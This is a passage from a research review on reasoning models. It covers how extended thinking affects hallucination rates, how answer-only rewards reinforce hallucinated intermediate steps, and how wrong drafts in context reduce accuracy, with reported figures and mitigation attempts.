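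Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce false answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), it made hallucinations less common in Grok-3 mini and a small DeepSeek model, but more common in GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *HalluWorld* (2026) found that the effect also varied by type of error within the same models. Extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what was in front of it from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its errors about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. The researchers suggest that predicting events gives a model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate steps.

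Rewarding only the final answer can also teach a model falsehoods, because it reinforces any false sentence in a chain that ends correctly. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that up to 55% of the sentences in such chains were hallucinated, and that models learned these claims well enough to choose them later over declining to answer. In a small check of 39 questions that offered both the truth and the hallucination, the model chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass through the data.

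### A weaker pull or a better interruption

If training removed the influence of earlier errors, a wrong solution in the context would do no harm once a model had recognized it as wrong. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reasoning models. The researchers put wrong drafts written by capable open models into the prompt and told each model to verify the draft before solving the problem. The results cover 13 competition problems from 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

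| Model | Accuracy without a draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

Telling the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, their new solutions still resembled the wrong draft in structure. In replies where the model itself had correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models did about as well as they did without a draft, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse.

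The drafts came from the prompt, so this experiment measures how wrong text in general affects a model. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in the models' own reasoning. When they deleted the abandoned attempts from chains that had ended in a wrong answer and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially. Even abandoned attempts had affected what the models wrote next.

For most of the models tested, training seems to have added a habit that interrupts the pull of earlier errors without removing it. That also fits Tsui's finding that the word "Wait" led models to correct many answers while barely changing the internal difference between a model's own errors and a user's. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) identified a small set of internal features that make the word more or less likely. Altering these features led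 the model to start over, recall facts, express uncertainty or double-check, among other behaviors, so the word can lead to several kinds of reconsideration.

Models can also backtrack without writing any text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal states. These models switched from one answer to another in 32% of cases, usually away from the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, and were more accurate in those cases. The strongest models in Cheng and colleagues' tests also lost little accuracy, which could mean that the pull of earlier mistakes weakens with better training or that these models found the problems easy.

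Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to reduce a wrong draft's influence on the model. In the first, the model rewrote or filtered the draft before solving the problem. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Both methods helped, but neither restored the accuracy the model had without a draft.
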